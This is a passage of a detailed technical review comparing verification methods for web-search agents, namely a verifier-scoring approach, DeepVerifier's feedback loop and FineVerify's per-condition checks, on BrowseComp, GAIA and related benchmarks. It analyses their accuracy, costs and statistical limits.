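This score is the share of conditions the verifier confirms, not the probability that the answer is right. The West Bengal question has about five conditions, covering the date, the topic, the number of authors, one author's post and another's PhD. The fermented-food article meets all except the post in West Bengal, so it would score 0.8. The correct paper, on bread making, would score only 0.6 if the verifier found no pages confirming the post and the PhD.

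The score has this weakness because it treats missing evidence and contrary evidence alike. Clearly violating one condition should rule out an answer, but this formula lowers the score no more for a violation than for a condition on which the search found nothing.

The system can use the scores for best-of-N, which takes the answer from the highest-scoring run, or for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the runs that gave the same answer and takes the answer with the highest total. Suppose three runs return one article and score 0.4 each, two runs return another and score 0.8 each, and one run returns a third and scores 1.0. A majority vote picks the first article, weighted voting picks the second (1.6 against 1.2 and 1.0), and best-of-N picks the third.

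Ties are likely with best-of-N because a question with five conditions allows only six scores. Weighted voting uses agreement between runs to separate tied answers. The researchers also checked each answer several times and averaged the scores, which makes ties rarer.

### What the checks added

The main comparison starts from a majority vote over a set of finished runs. The researchers then either added more runs to the vote or kept the existing runs and checked their answers.

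| Model | Starting score | After more runs | After checking the existing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 35.7% | 40.8%, for about 560 more calls | 45%, for about 100 more calls |
| K2 | about 10% | 15.2%, for about 370 more calls | 18%, for about 77 more calls |

The 2025 text describes GLM-4.5's starting score as the result of a vote over 8 runs, but 16 is more likely. In the 2026 version, 8 runs scored 30.6% and used 284 calls, or about 35 each. At that rate, 560 calls would cover 16 more runs, bringing the total from 16 to 32. The 100 verification calls would then cover 16 checks of about six calls each. Including the original runs, the checked system used about 670 calls per question and the larger vote used about 1,130.

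The baseline made more calls and still scored lower, so extra computing, at least as measured in calls, cannot explain the result. But on 100 questions, the difference between 45% and 40.8% is about four questions, which is well within sampling error.

The extra samples give firmer evidence for the narrower claim that checking beats voting on the same answers. Zeng and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 eight times per question on three separate sets of 100 BrowseComp questions. Majority vote scored 30.1%, 30.9% and 32.0%, while best-of-8 with the verifier scored 39%, 38% and 40%. The average gain was 8 points, or 24 of the 300 questions. Chance could plausibly explain a gain that large only if checking had changed whether the answer was right on about half of the questions.

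Most of the benefit came from the first check. With eight runs per question, checking each answer once raised GLM-4.5's score from 30.6% to 39%, K2's from 10% to 18% and Qwen3-2507's from 16.9% to 20%. Making the verifier continue after its first verdict changed these scores by between −1 and +2 points, while averaging several checks instead added 1 to 3 points. For GLM-4.5, averaging brought the score to 42% but raised the total number of calls from 334 to 498. Differences of one to three questions are too small to show which kind of extra checking is better.

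On the original sample, at least one of GLM-4.5's eight runs was right on 46.4% of questions, and the verifier led to a right answer on 39%. A perfect verifier would therefore have added about 7 points, while all eight runs missed the answer on the other 53.6% of questions. At that stage, GLM-4.5 had more to gain from better searching than from better checking. The reverse was true of Qwen3-2507. The most elaborate version of its system, with many runs and four checks per answer, reached only 29%, although at least one of 32 runs had the right answer on 74% of questions.

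The experiments do not show how much of the gain depends on the verifier's searches, because they do not include a verifier that reads the same candidate answers without searching, or a vote weighted by the search agent's own confidence. Later researchers used this verifier as a baseline for another method, FineVerify.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Zeng and colleagues attribute the savings to answers being easier to check than to find. One BrowseComp question asks for a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a well-known record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could mean looking through hundreds of titles, but once someone proposes one, a few searches can test each clue.

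The table gives the average number of tool calls each model made to solve a question and to check an answer. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and the GAIA figures cover only questions that need no images or other media. The last row divides the average for solving GAIA questions by the average for checking answers to them.

| Calls to solve / to check | GLM-4.5 | K2 | Qwen3-2507 |
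|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |
| GAIA ratio | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 made 75.3 calls to solve a question, 4.2 times as many as it made to check an answer. The 75.3 calls cannot come from the main comparison, where runs were limited to 50. They probably include forced continuation, which more than doubled the model's calls. In the main comparison, the model appears to have made about 35 calls per run and 6 per check, a ratio closer to 6.

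The argument is weaker on GAIA, where K2 needed almost as many calls to check an answer as to find one. Some questions have only one condition, and testing it means answering the question again. For example, a question in another benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, asks how much text OpenAI's codex-1 agent could take in at once as of May 2025. Checking the answer, 192,000 tokens, still requires finding the page that states it. On that benchmark, adding a verifier to eight runs of GLM-4.5 raised the score only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

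Even BrowseComp questions can contain conditions of this kind. To confirm that a game was the first in its series with a Chinese dub, an agent must either find a page with that fact or check the earlier games. Questions that ask for the largest, the latest or the total number of something have the same problem, because one page about the proposed answer cannot rule out the alternatives.

Checking can also take little effort without helping much. GLM-4.5's ratio was higher on BrowseComp-zh (5.4) than on BrowseComp, but the verifier helped less. Across three sets totalling 289 questions, best-of-8 averaged 43.2% and majority vote 40.2%. At least one of the eight runs was right on 65.6% of those questions, so the verifier closed only about an eighth of the gap between voting and perfect selection, compared with almost half on BrowseComp.

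The number of calls measures how long a verifier searched before stopping. Agents that answer too early may also stop checking too early, in which case the number would understate how many calls accurate checking requires. The researchers do not report how often the verifier gave wrong answers high scores, so their call counts cannot show whether this happened.

### What a tool call measures

The number of tool calls is a rough measure of the work done, because one call could involve much more work than another. Each call went to a tool in which another model, always K2 in the main experiments, chose pages, ran follow-up queries and extracted text. The choice of model inside the tool also affected accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini replaced K2, GLM-4.5 made a similar number of calls but scored 12% instead of 19%.

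Counting calls may understate the advantage of checking, because a search agent usually rereads its growing memory at each step. If every call adds the same amount of text and the agent rereads all of it each time, total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. A run of 75 calls would then involve about 17 times as much reading as a check of 18 calls, although a provider can store and reuse part of that work.

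Zeng and colleagues repeated the GLM-4.5 comparison using tokens instead of calls, and the verifier still gave more accuracy for the same number of tokens. Their totals average about 300 tokens per call, which seems too few to include repeated reading of a long memory. The token count supports their conclusion but doesn't fully measure the computation used. Neither count measures waiting time. The runs can all happen at once, but an answer can't be checked until a run has produced it.

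### Comparisons with commercial systems

The researchers then combined forced continuation, many runs and repeated checks into what they call "Heavy" versions of the models. GLM-4.5 Heavy ran 32 times on each BrowseComp question, checked every answer four times and chose the one with the highest average score. It answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, which the researchers describe as on par with OpenAI's o3 (55.0% in their own test) and Deep Research (51.5%, a published figure).

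That describes the scores fairly but leaves out the resources used to get them. GLM-4.5 Heavy used 32 runs and 128 checks per question. This comes to about 4,700 tool calls at the averages in the table above, or about 1,900 at the lower averages from the main comparison. The o3 score is for single runs. OpenAI does not disclose how much computing Deep Research uses, so outsiders cannot compare the systems at equal compute. With 100 questions, the 54% score also has a 95% interval of about 44% to 64%, which includes both commercial scores.

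Only part of GLM-4.5 Heavy's 35-point improvement over a single pass can come from checking. A majority vote over 32 runs, without forced continuation or a verifier, raised the score from 19% to 41%. Adding both produced the remaining 13 points.

The paper's highest score, 69%, came from running Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for long searches, 16 times per question. A single run scored 43%. Tongyi DeepResearch was a poor verifier, so GLM-4.5 checked its answers, although GLM-4.5 never scored above 27% in a single run. This may mean that a model can recognise many answers it could not have found. But voting alone may have produced much of the 26-point gain, and the paper does not report a majority-vote score for Tongyi DeepResearch's 16 runs.

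### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

Single agents have since passed all of these systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed that model at 91.5% on BrowseComp, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%. In August, OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, tested several search set-ups and measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 in the best one, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. The leading models' scores are therefore too close to rank them with confidence.

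Open models are close behind. In October, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed Kimi K3, the successor to the K2 series, at 91.2% and AREX-2 at 84.0%. AREX-2 has 27 billion parameters, about as many as Tongyi DeepResearch, but it can take up to 1,500 steps on a question. Claude Opus 5 had a budget of 10 million tokens per question. A single agent's score in 2026 can therefore reflect far more searching than one from 2025.

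Some developers also report scores for several agents working together. Steel.dev lists both kinds of result for these models:

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% |

The gains of 2 to 5 points do not measure the effect of checking alone, because the extra agents also search and the budgets may differ. They are much smaller than the gains of 26 and 35 points for the best Heavy versions, partly because an agent that already scores 90% can improve by at most 10 points. At the rates in the earlier worked example, one round of checking would lower that agent's score by almost 4 points.

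## Ten rounds of feedback on GAIA: DeepVerifier

Zeng and colleagues' verifier could only choose among answers that an agent had already found. DeepVerifier, which Wan and colleagues released in January 2026, can also reject an answer and write instructions for the agent to try again, up to ten times. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.2% to 60.1% after four rounds, then fell to 58.9% by the tenth.

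### From a finished run to new instructions

The agent is Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an openly available system in which a main agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents that search, open pages or take screenshots. The runs that the team studied while designing the verifier averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once.

Wan and colleagues give the example of a question about a researcher's earliest publication, which an agent can get wrong by relying on an incomplete secondary source. Suppose the agent opened a profile on some other site, saw that the oldest paper there dated from 2003, and gave that paper as its answer. The check would run like this:

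1. The model summarises the trajectory, listing the sources and facts from each step. One entry would give the profile page and the 2003 paper.
2. It compares the summary with a list of common failures and notes anything suspicious. Here it might note that the agent relied on a secondary source.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions, each with a source to consult and a yes-or-no answer. One might ask whether the researcher's own CV lists anything before 2003.
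4. An agent with web access answers these questions. In this case it finds a 1999 paper on the CV.
5. A judge reads the results and scores the original answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct).

A score of 3 or 4 ends the loop. If the score is 1 or 2, the model writes a short reflection and up to three instructions (for example, to open the CV and take the earliest entry). The agent then tries the question again.

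The agent in step 4 receives only a source and a question, without the original reasoning. As in Chain-of-Verification, this separation makes the model less likely to repeat its own mistakes. This matters because DeepVerifier uses the same model for every role.

DeepVerifier checks only what looks suspicious in the summary. Unlike FineVerify, it does not test each condition of the question in turn, so a wrong answer may get little scrutiny if its trajectory has no obvious problems.

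### The list of 555 errors

The list of failures in step 2 comes from 90 runs on WebAggregatorQA, whose questions require an agent to combine information from several web pages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered incorrectly in slightly more than half of the runs. Two research staff compared each failed run with a human solution to the same question and noted every specific mistake, such as missing a key piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. After merging duplicates, they had 555 error points, or about 12 per failed run.

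The team grouped these into five classes and thirteen subclasses:

- The largest class is finding sources, which includes consulting the wrong evidence and searching too generically.
- Reasoning errors come next. These include premature conclusions, misinterpretations and invented or overconfident claims.
- Some errors come from misunderstanding the question or drifting away from it.
- Action errors include trouble with web pages, badly formatted commands and using the wrong kind of tool.
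- Some runs reached the step limit without finishing.

This seems to conflict with SearchAuditor, where most failures were not mainly caused by a gap in the search. But Liang and colleagues assigned each failed run one cause, while Wan and colleagues counted every mistake, and an agent has many chances to open a poor source during a long run. Wan and colleagues' "finding sources" class also includes trusting the wrong page, which SearchAuditor counts separately from failing to search.

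The list is a reasonable guide to where to look for errors, but its categories are not precise. On average, 63% of one annotator's error points also appeared in the other's notes, so each recorded many mistakes that the other did not. The abstract describes the taxonomy as automatically constructed, but people marked the errors and developed the categories.

Using WebAggregatorQA for this step was a good choice because it kept the test questions out of the design. However, the experiments do not show how much the list itself contributes, because Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier without the entire question-writing stage but not with only the list removed.

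### How well it judges

The team compared DeepVerifier with two reduced versions. One had no question-writing stage, so an agent with web access judged the whole answer. The other kept that stage but did no new searches. In the table, precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 wrong and 48 right.

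| Checker | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 75.0% | 71.4% | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Agent judging the whole answer | 87.0% | 47.6% | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| Judge without searches | 100% | 14.3% | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

The judge without searches caught only obvious problems, such as a run that had crashed. It missed invented facts and answers that relied on secondary sources. It had nothing to compare the agent's summary with, and a confident summary can look much the same whether the search was good or bad. Adding the searches caught 24 more wrong answers but also caused 10 false rejections. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this is good evidence that giving the judge new information matters.

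The agent that judged the whole answer could search too, but it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Wan and colleagues found that it tended to check every step by solving the task again. In the example above, it would probably search for the researcher's publications, find the same profile page and reach the same 2003 paper, so its agreement would add almost no evidence. The question of whether the CV lists anything earlier sends the verifier to a different source and is much easier to answer than the original question.

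However, DeepVerifier is only slightly more accurate overall, with 22 mistaken verdicts against the whole-answer agent's 25. It is mainly stricter, accepting 10 fewer wrong answers and rejecting 7 more correct ones. The 12-point improvement in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, mostly reflects this strictness.

Whether the extra strictness helps depends on the agent. The 17 additional rejections raise accuracy only if the agent corrects rejected wrong answers at more than 0.7 times the rate at which it replaces rejected right answers with wrong ones. An agent that readily abandons its answers might do better with the more lenient verifier. All round-by-round results use the full DeepVerifier, so they do not show which verifier leads to higher accuracy.

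The balance also depends on how accurate the agent is to start with. At these error rates, DeepVerifier would reject about 34 wrong answers and 11 right ones per 100 GAIA questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 7 wrong answers and 19 right ones for an agent that starts at 90% accuracy. A newer model would probably also be a better verifier, but it would need to reject right answers much less often for the loop to be worth running.

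### Accuracy by round

The table shows accuracy before any feedback and after two, four and ten rounds. The gains are in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Start | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 10 rounds | Best gain | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GAIA | 52.2% | 56.5% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xbench-DeepSearch | 41% | 47% | 45% | 44% | 6 | 3 |
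| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BrowseComp | 5% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, GAIA | 29.5% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Most of Claude's improvement on GAIA came from questions that require web browsing. At the best round, it had gained 12.2 points (about 11 questions) on those 90 questions and 2.6 points (about 2 questions) on the other 75, which depend more on files and reasoning. This is probably because the follow-up questions are about what a source contains, which does little to help an agent that has made a mistake in a calculation.

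GPT-4.1 gained about five questions by the second round. After that, its score went back and forth by a single question.

The final scores are a safer guide than the best round's scores, which partly reflect luck. On xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese-language set of search questions, rounds one to ten scored 42, 47, 41, 45, 44, 43, 44, 42, 44 and 44. The 47 looks like an outlier, and the average is 43.6, a gain of 2.6 points. Someone who chose four rounds based on the GAIA results would have gained 4 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

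These results rest on small numbers of questions. Claude's final gain on GAIA is about 11 questions out of 165, which would be significant at the 0.05 level in an exact McNemar's test only if the loop had changed no more than seven answers from right to wrong. The whole-number scores on BrowseComp suggest a sample of 100 questions, where even five corrected answers and no new errors would give p = 0.06. The results all point in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but only the GAIA web questions show a large one.

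### Why accuracy peaks and then slips

Wan and colleagues tracked how often answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong in each round. Corrections were more common at first but declined quickly, while new errors were rarer but continued in later rounds.

Suppose, for example, that every round turns 2 correct answers into wrong ones, while the number of fixes falls from 6 in the first round to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The number of correct answers then changes by +4, +2, +1, 0 and −1. Accuracy peaks after the third round, stays level in the fourth and falls in the fifth, even though the agent is still fixing errors.

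Fixes decline partly because the easiest errors are fixed first, and probably also because DeepVerifier accepts some wrong answers, which then leave the loop. In the test above, it accepted 12 of the 42 wrong answers, or 29%. If a wrong answer had that chance of being accepted at every check, and the agent never fixed it, it would have a 74% chance of being accepted within four checks. By the later rounds, most of the remaining errors would already have been accepted and could no longer be corrected.

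The reason breaks continue is less obvious. Most right answers pass the first check and leave the loop. The right answers that remain are those the verifier has already wrongly rejected, perhaps because the page that confirms the answer is hard to find. The verifier may miss that page again in the next round, and each rejection gives the agent another reason to change its answer.

The results on xbench-DeepSearch are consistent with this. The score fell from 47% to 41% in the third round. Assuming the usual 100 questions, the agent must have replaced at least six right answers that the verifier had just rejected, since accepted answers cannot change. At the false-rejection rate in the test above (10 of 48), only one or two right answers would still have been in the feedback loop by then. For six to remain, the verifier would have had to reject about 45% of right answers at every check, or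 keep rejecting the same ones. Either way, its verdicts on xbench-DeepSearch were probably worse than the precision and recall figures suggest.

### Training a small model to check

The team also tried to teach these skills to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran DeepVerifier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 400 answers to WebAggregatorQA questions and kept only the checks with the right verdict. After balancing acceptances and rejections, they had 4,646 training examples. They mixed these with the examples that Cognitive Kernel-Pro's developers had used to train their own 8B model.

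The resulting model, DeepVerifier-8B, rose from 26.7% to 32.2% on GAIA over ten rounds. Unlike Claude, it ended at its best score, though it had already reached 31.0% after two rounds. The model trained only on the Cognitive Kernel-Pro examples gained 2.6 points, and the original Qwen3-8B hardly improved.

The verification examples may have roughly doubled the gain, from 2.6 to 5.5 points, but the difference is only about five questions. The examples also came from Claude, a much stronger model, so the gain may partly reflect what the small model learned about searching and reading, not only about checking.

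### The missing retry baseline

All of these gains are measured against a single pass. Wan and colleagues do not report results for a majority vote or plain retries with the same amount of computing, so the extra attempts alone could explain part of the improvement.

They argue that such methods would be unreliable because the same failures recur across runs. Some do, but in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs found many answers that a single run had missed.

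Wan and colleagues also describe their loop as more efficient than rerunning the whole task many times, because it is limited to three follow-up questions and stops once the verifier accepts an answer. This is plausible, but they give no token or search counts for the loop.

If the verifier's error rates held in every round and no answer changed, the agent would average roughly 1.3 retries per question over ten rounds, since most right answers pass at once. That is 2.3 runs and about as many checks, so a fair baseline might be a majority vote over three to five runs, depending on how much compute each check takes. The paper omits this baseline, though it would be much easier to run than ten full attempts.

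A second control would keep DeepVerifier's verdicts but send the agent back without instructions, to show how much the written feedback adds. Choosing which answers to retry is useful in itself, because the agent doesn't retry a right answer that passes and so can't abandon it. The feedback probably adds something too, since SearchAuditor's repair instructions fixed more runs than plain restarts did, although that experiment included no right answers for the agent to abandon.

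### When the verifier supplies the answer

The prompt for writing feedback allows the model to suggest an answer if it can work one out from the available information. In the example of the researcher's CV, the follow-up search has already found the 1999 paper, so the model can name it in the feedback and the agent only has to repeat it.

This flaw differs from the one in the self-correction experiments of 2023, which used the answer key to decide when to stop. DeepVerifier has no access to the key. Its suggestions come from the agent's run or from its own searches, so a correct one would help a user just as it helps on GAIA.

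Some of the improvement may come from the verifier solving the question itself, rather than from the agent learning to search better from criticism. The paper does not report how often the feedback contained the final answer, so its results don't separate the two effects.

Suggesting an answer also weakens the next check. If the agent adopts the suggestion, DeepVerifier judges its own answer, using the same model and possibly the same sources. Models tend to accept their own errors, so a wrong suggestion is more likely to pass than an ordinary wrong answer.

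Correct answers are especially at risk when the judge rejects them by mistake, because the feedback prompt still describes them as wrong and asks for instructions that will lead to the correct answer. The model writing the feedback cannot reply that the original answer was right. Letting it withdraw the rejection would be a simple change and might reduce the number of correct answers that become wrong in later rounds.

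### The range in the abstract

Wan and colleagues published the paper in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. Its abstract still gives gains of 8% to 11% on "challenging subsets" of GAIA and XBench with capable closed models. These gains are in percentage points and match only some of the results. The 8 appears to be Claude's best-round gain on the full GAIA set (7.9 points), and the 11 is its final gain on the web questions (11.1 points).

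The xbench-DeepSearch gains, 3 points at the end and 6 at the best round, fall below the 8–11 point range. So do all the results for GPT-4.1, the other closed model, which never gained more than 3.3 points on any part of GAIA. The introduction is more accurate because it gives the 8–11 range for GAIA alone and lists 3–6 points separately for xbench-DeepSearch. The final gain of 6.7 points over a single pass is the figure to compare with other methods on the full GAIA set.

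## Choosing among the same candidate answers: FineVerify

DeepVerifier's results did not show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from extra attempts. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by applying several selection methods to the same four runs of a search agent. Their method, FineVerify, splits the question into conditions and searches for evidence on each one. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, it answered 67.4% of questions correctly, against 59.2% for a single run. But choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, with no further checking, reached 65.8%.

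### One check per condition

The same model acts as search agent and verifier. The verifier first splits the question into statements that a search could confirm or refute. This list then stays fixed, so every candidate answer faces the same tests. The system works in rounds:

1. The agent answers the question from scratch.
2. The verifier searches for evidence on each statement and marks it supported, contradicted or not found.
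3. The system turns the marks into numbers and averages them.
4. If the average is 1, the system returns the answer and stops. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a set limit, and then returns the answer with the highest score.

For m statements with marks j₁ to jₘ, the score is

s = (1/m) Σ φ(jᵢ)

where φ converts a mark into a number. In the main experiments, "supported" counts as 1 and the other two marks count as 0.

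Suppose a question asks for a lighthouse that opened before 1880, stands on an island, was automated in the 1980s and appears on a postage stamp, and whose last keeper published a memoir. The agent proposes Skerry Head on its first run and Gull Rock on its second.

| Condition | Skerry Head | Gull Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before 1880 | Supported | Supported |
| Stands on an island | Supported | Supported |
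| Became automatic in the 1980s | Contradicted (1991) | Supported |
| Last keeper published a memoir | Not found | Supported |
| Appears on a postage stamp | Supported | Not found |
| Score | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Neither answer scores 1, so the agent tries again. If the third and fourth runs both return Skerry Head, the system reuses the stored score of 0.6 instead of repeating the check. A majority vote would pick Skerry Head by three to one, but FineVerify returns Gull Rock. If the verifier had found the stamp, the system would have stopped after the second run.

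Stopping early doesn't change which answer is chosen, because a later answer replaces an earlier one only if it scores higher. However, a wrong answer with a perfect score also ends the search. Unlike DeepVerifier, FineVerify gives the agent no feedback between runs.

The way the model splits a question also determines how much each condition counts toward the score. The prompt's example splits the West Bengal question into eight statements, three of them about the publication's topic. The fermented-food article would meet seven of the eight and score 0.88, even though the one it fails rules it out. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions may matter more than others.

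The verifier also receives the agent's explanation of its answer. The prompt permits using the explanation only to write queries, not as evidence. Those queries may still lead back to the page that misled the agent, and a model also tends to accept its own errors.

### How much the checking adds

The tests covered 564 questions: 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, 200 from DeepSearchQA (which requires combining facts from several sources), 100 from xbench-DeepSearch and the 64 public GAIA questions that need only search. The table shows accuracy across all of them and includes results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every method except the single run had the same four runs available.

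| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| Best-of-N by stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| One overall verification score | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Merging the four answers | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

With GPT-5-mini, FineVerify answered 46 more questions correctly than a single run, a gain of 8.2 points. Best-of-N, which runs the agent four times and keeps the answer with the highest confidence, gained 37 questions without any separate check, or about four-fifths of FineVerify's improvement. Majority vote gained only five, so it is a poor measure of what extra attempts can achieve when right answers are rare and scattered.

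In merging, the model reads all the proposed answers and writes a final one. FineVerify beat merging by 1.1 points, or six questions. By McNemar's test, a lead of six would be significant at the 0.05 level only if FineVerify correctly answered every question that merging did. With Gemini 3 Flash, the lead was one question. These leads are too small to show that FineVerify is better than merging.

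The comparison with one overall score is more informative. In that method, adapted from Zeng and colleagues' verifier, the model searches for evidence and then estimates the share of conditions that an answer meets. Both verifiers had the same model, tools and candidates, and each checked an answer once. FineVerify got 15 more questions right with GPT-5-mini and 10 more with Gemini. This is fairly good evidence that checking against an explicit, fixed list is better than asking for an overall score.

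Selecting by the overall score also did slightly worse than best-of-N for both models, even though best-of-N uses no new searches. Selecting by the agent's own confidence might therefore have achieved part of the gain that Zeng and colleagues measured over a majority vote.

This would depend on the model, though. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found a calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 9% for GPT-5, 40% for gpt-oss-120b and 55% for GPT-4.1. Best-of-N may well be a weaker alternative for models whose stated confidence is a less reliable guide to whether they are right.

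Both verifiers had an advantage over best-of-N on BrowseComp-Plus because they could open whole documents, while the agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each. Chen and colleagues found that adding a tool for opening full documents raised GPT-4.1's own accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. This can explain little of FineVerify's lead over best-of-N for GPT-5-mini, since only two of the nine questions came from BrowseComp-Plus. For Gemini, six of the eight did, so access to full documents may account for much of the lead.

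### Selection when a right answer exists

Zhao and colleagues also measured selection accuracy to judge the choice of answer separately from the search. Selection accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly among those with at least one correct candidate. With GPT-5-mini, it was 90.7% for FineVerify, 88.5% for best-of-N and 87.1% for the overall score. With Gemini, it was 94.1%, 92.4% and 92.0%, respectively.

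Dividing accuracy by selection accuracy gives the score that a perfect selector would have reached. The table does this for GPT-5-mini.

| Benchmark | Conditions per question | FineVerify's accuracy | Perfect selector | Selection accuracy, FineVerify | Selection accuracy, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 12.9 | 60.5% | 61% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| DeepSearchQA | 3.3 | 77.0% | 87% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
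| xbench-DeepSearch | 4.0 | 53.0% | 66% | 80.3% | 78.8% |
| GAIA, search only | 3.8 | 81.3% | 91% | 89.7% | 82.8% |

Across all four benchmarks, a perfect selector would have scored 74.3%. FineVerify got 184 questions wrong, and on about 145 of them none of the four runs had found the right answer. Better checking could have corrected only the other 39 or so.

On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify missed about one right answer. The benchmark's questions have many conditions, so two candidates rarely tie. It is also unusually easy for a verifier because its fixed collection holds evidence for every clue. If a search finds no support for a condition, the most likely reason is that the answer is wrong.

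On the open web, a verifier can also miss evidence that exists. One DeepSearchQA question required the answer to be among the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per million people in 2023. Finland was the right answer, but the OECD's page opened with data for 2022. The 2023 data appeared only after clicking a control that did not change the page's address. The verifier could not click it, so it marked the condition "not found".

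*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found a larger selection problem in tests on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Running each task four times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one success by roughly half on average, but the agents often failed to pick the successful run. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally gave worse results than letting models judge their own runs.

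That last result is weaker evidence for self-checking than it seems. Li and colleagues scored self-judgment only on runs that had succeeded, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues did not try a verifier from another model family, so it is unknown whether one would have caught errors that GPT-5-mini and Gemini missed in their own answers.

### More runs and what they cost

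On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one run of GPT-5-mini per question to 60.5% with four, 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. Majority vote's accuracy barely changed. Best-of-N and the overall score improved at first, then levelled off or grew slowly, while merging stopped improving after 12 runs. FineVerify's lead was much clearer in this test than with four runs, but the test covered only one model and one benchmark.

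Adding candidates also makes it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. If each distinct wrong answer had a 2% chance of a perfect score, the chance that at least one would pass would be 6% with three wrong answers and 26% with 15. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the gap between a model's selections and perfect selection widened as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many questions had a right answer among the 16 runs, so it is unclear how large that gap was for FineVerify at 16 runs.

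With 12 runs, GPT-5-mini using FineVerify outscored a single run of the larger GPT-5 in the same setting, but it probably cost more. FineVerify cost 44 cents per BrowseComp-Plus question with four runs, and 12 runs would cost more, up to three times as much. Chen and colleagues paid about $361 to run GPT-5 with the same retriever on all 830 questions, or 43 cents each, and it scored 70.1%. The comparison is rough because their bill may include discounts for repeated text that Zhao and colleagues left out. Still, anyone with access to GPT-5 would have had little reason to run GPT-5-mini 12 times.

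FineVerify's costs look better when compared with those of methods that use the same model. The table gives the average cost per question for GPT-5-mini across all four benchmarks.

| Method | Cost per question |
|---|---|
| Single run | $0.11 |
| Vote or best-of-N, four runs | $0.41 |
| FineVerify, up to four runs | $0.45 |
| Merging | $0.48 |
| One overall verification score | $0.59 |

FineVerify cost only about 10% more than best-of-N, so extra spending cannot explain much of its lead. On the GAIA questions, it cost less than the four runs alone (24 cents against 28) because it often stopped before the fourth run.

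FineVerify's saving over a verifier that gives one overall score comes largely from stopping early and reusing stored checks. An overall-score verifier could do both, so the saving does not show that checking conditions one by one takes less work. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each candidate went through about 13 checks, FineVerify cost a cent more.

Merging added about 7 cents to the cost of the four runs, which seems a lot for reading four short answers. The model may have done considerable reasoning or searching while merging, which would make merging partly a form of checking too. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that merging discards the evidence gathered during the runs, because the model receives only the final solutions.

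### Wrong answers that pass many checks

Zhao and colleagues examined five right and five wrong BrowseComp-Plus answers from each model. For the right answers, the verifiers marked about 95% and 97% of the conditions as supported. For the wrong answers, GPT-5-mini marked 43.3% as supported and Gemini marked 80.7%.

Most of these marks were correct. Human reviewers overturned only one of the 26 "supported" marks that GPT-5-mini gave to wrong answers and four of the 67 that Gemini gave. The wrong answers met many of the conditions, which is unsurprising because the agent had found them by searching for those conditions.

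Meeting some conditions is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. In one question, the answer is the husband of an author who founded a publishing company in the year that an East Asian country first sent a crewed mission to space. An agent that finds the right author but names the wrong man still meets every condition about the author, the company and the mission. Other conditions, such as a birth in the 1950s, fit millions of people.

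Meeting 80% of the conditions is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, but a wrong answer with that score should still lose to a right answer that meets 97%. If none of the candidates is right, FineVerify still returns the one with the highest score, however low that score is. The experiments do not test whether the system could use the score to decide when to abstain. The difference between the two models is also uncertain, because it is based on five wrong answers for each model.

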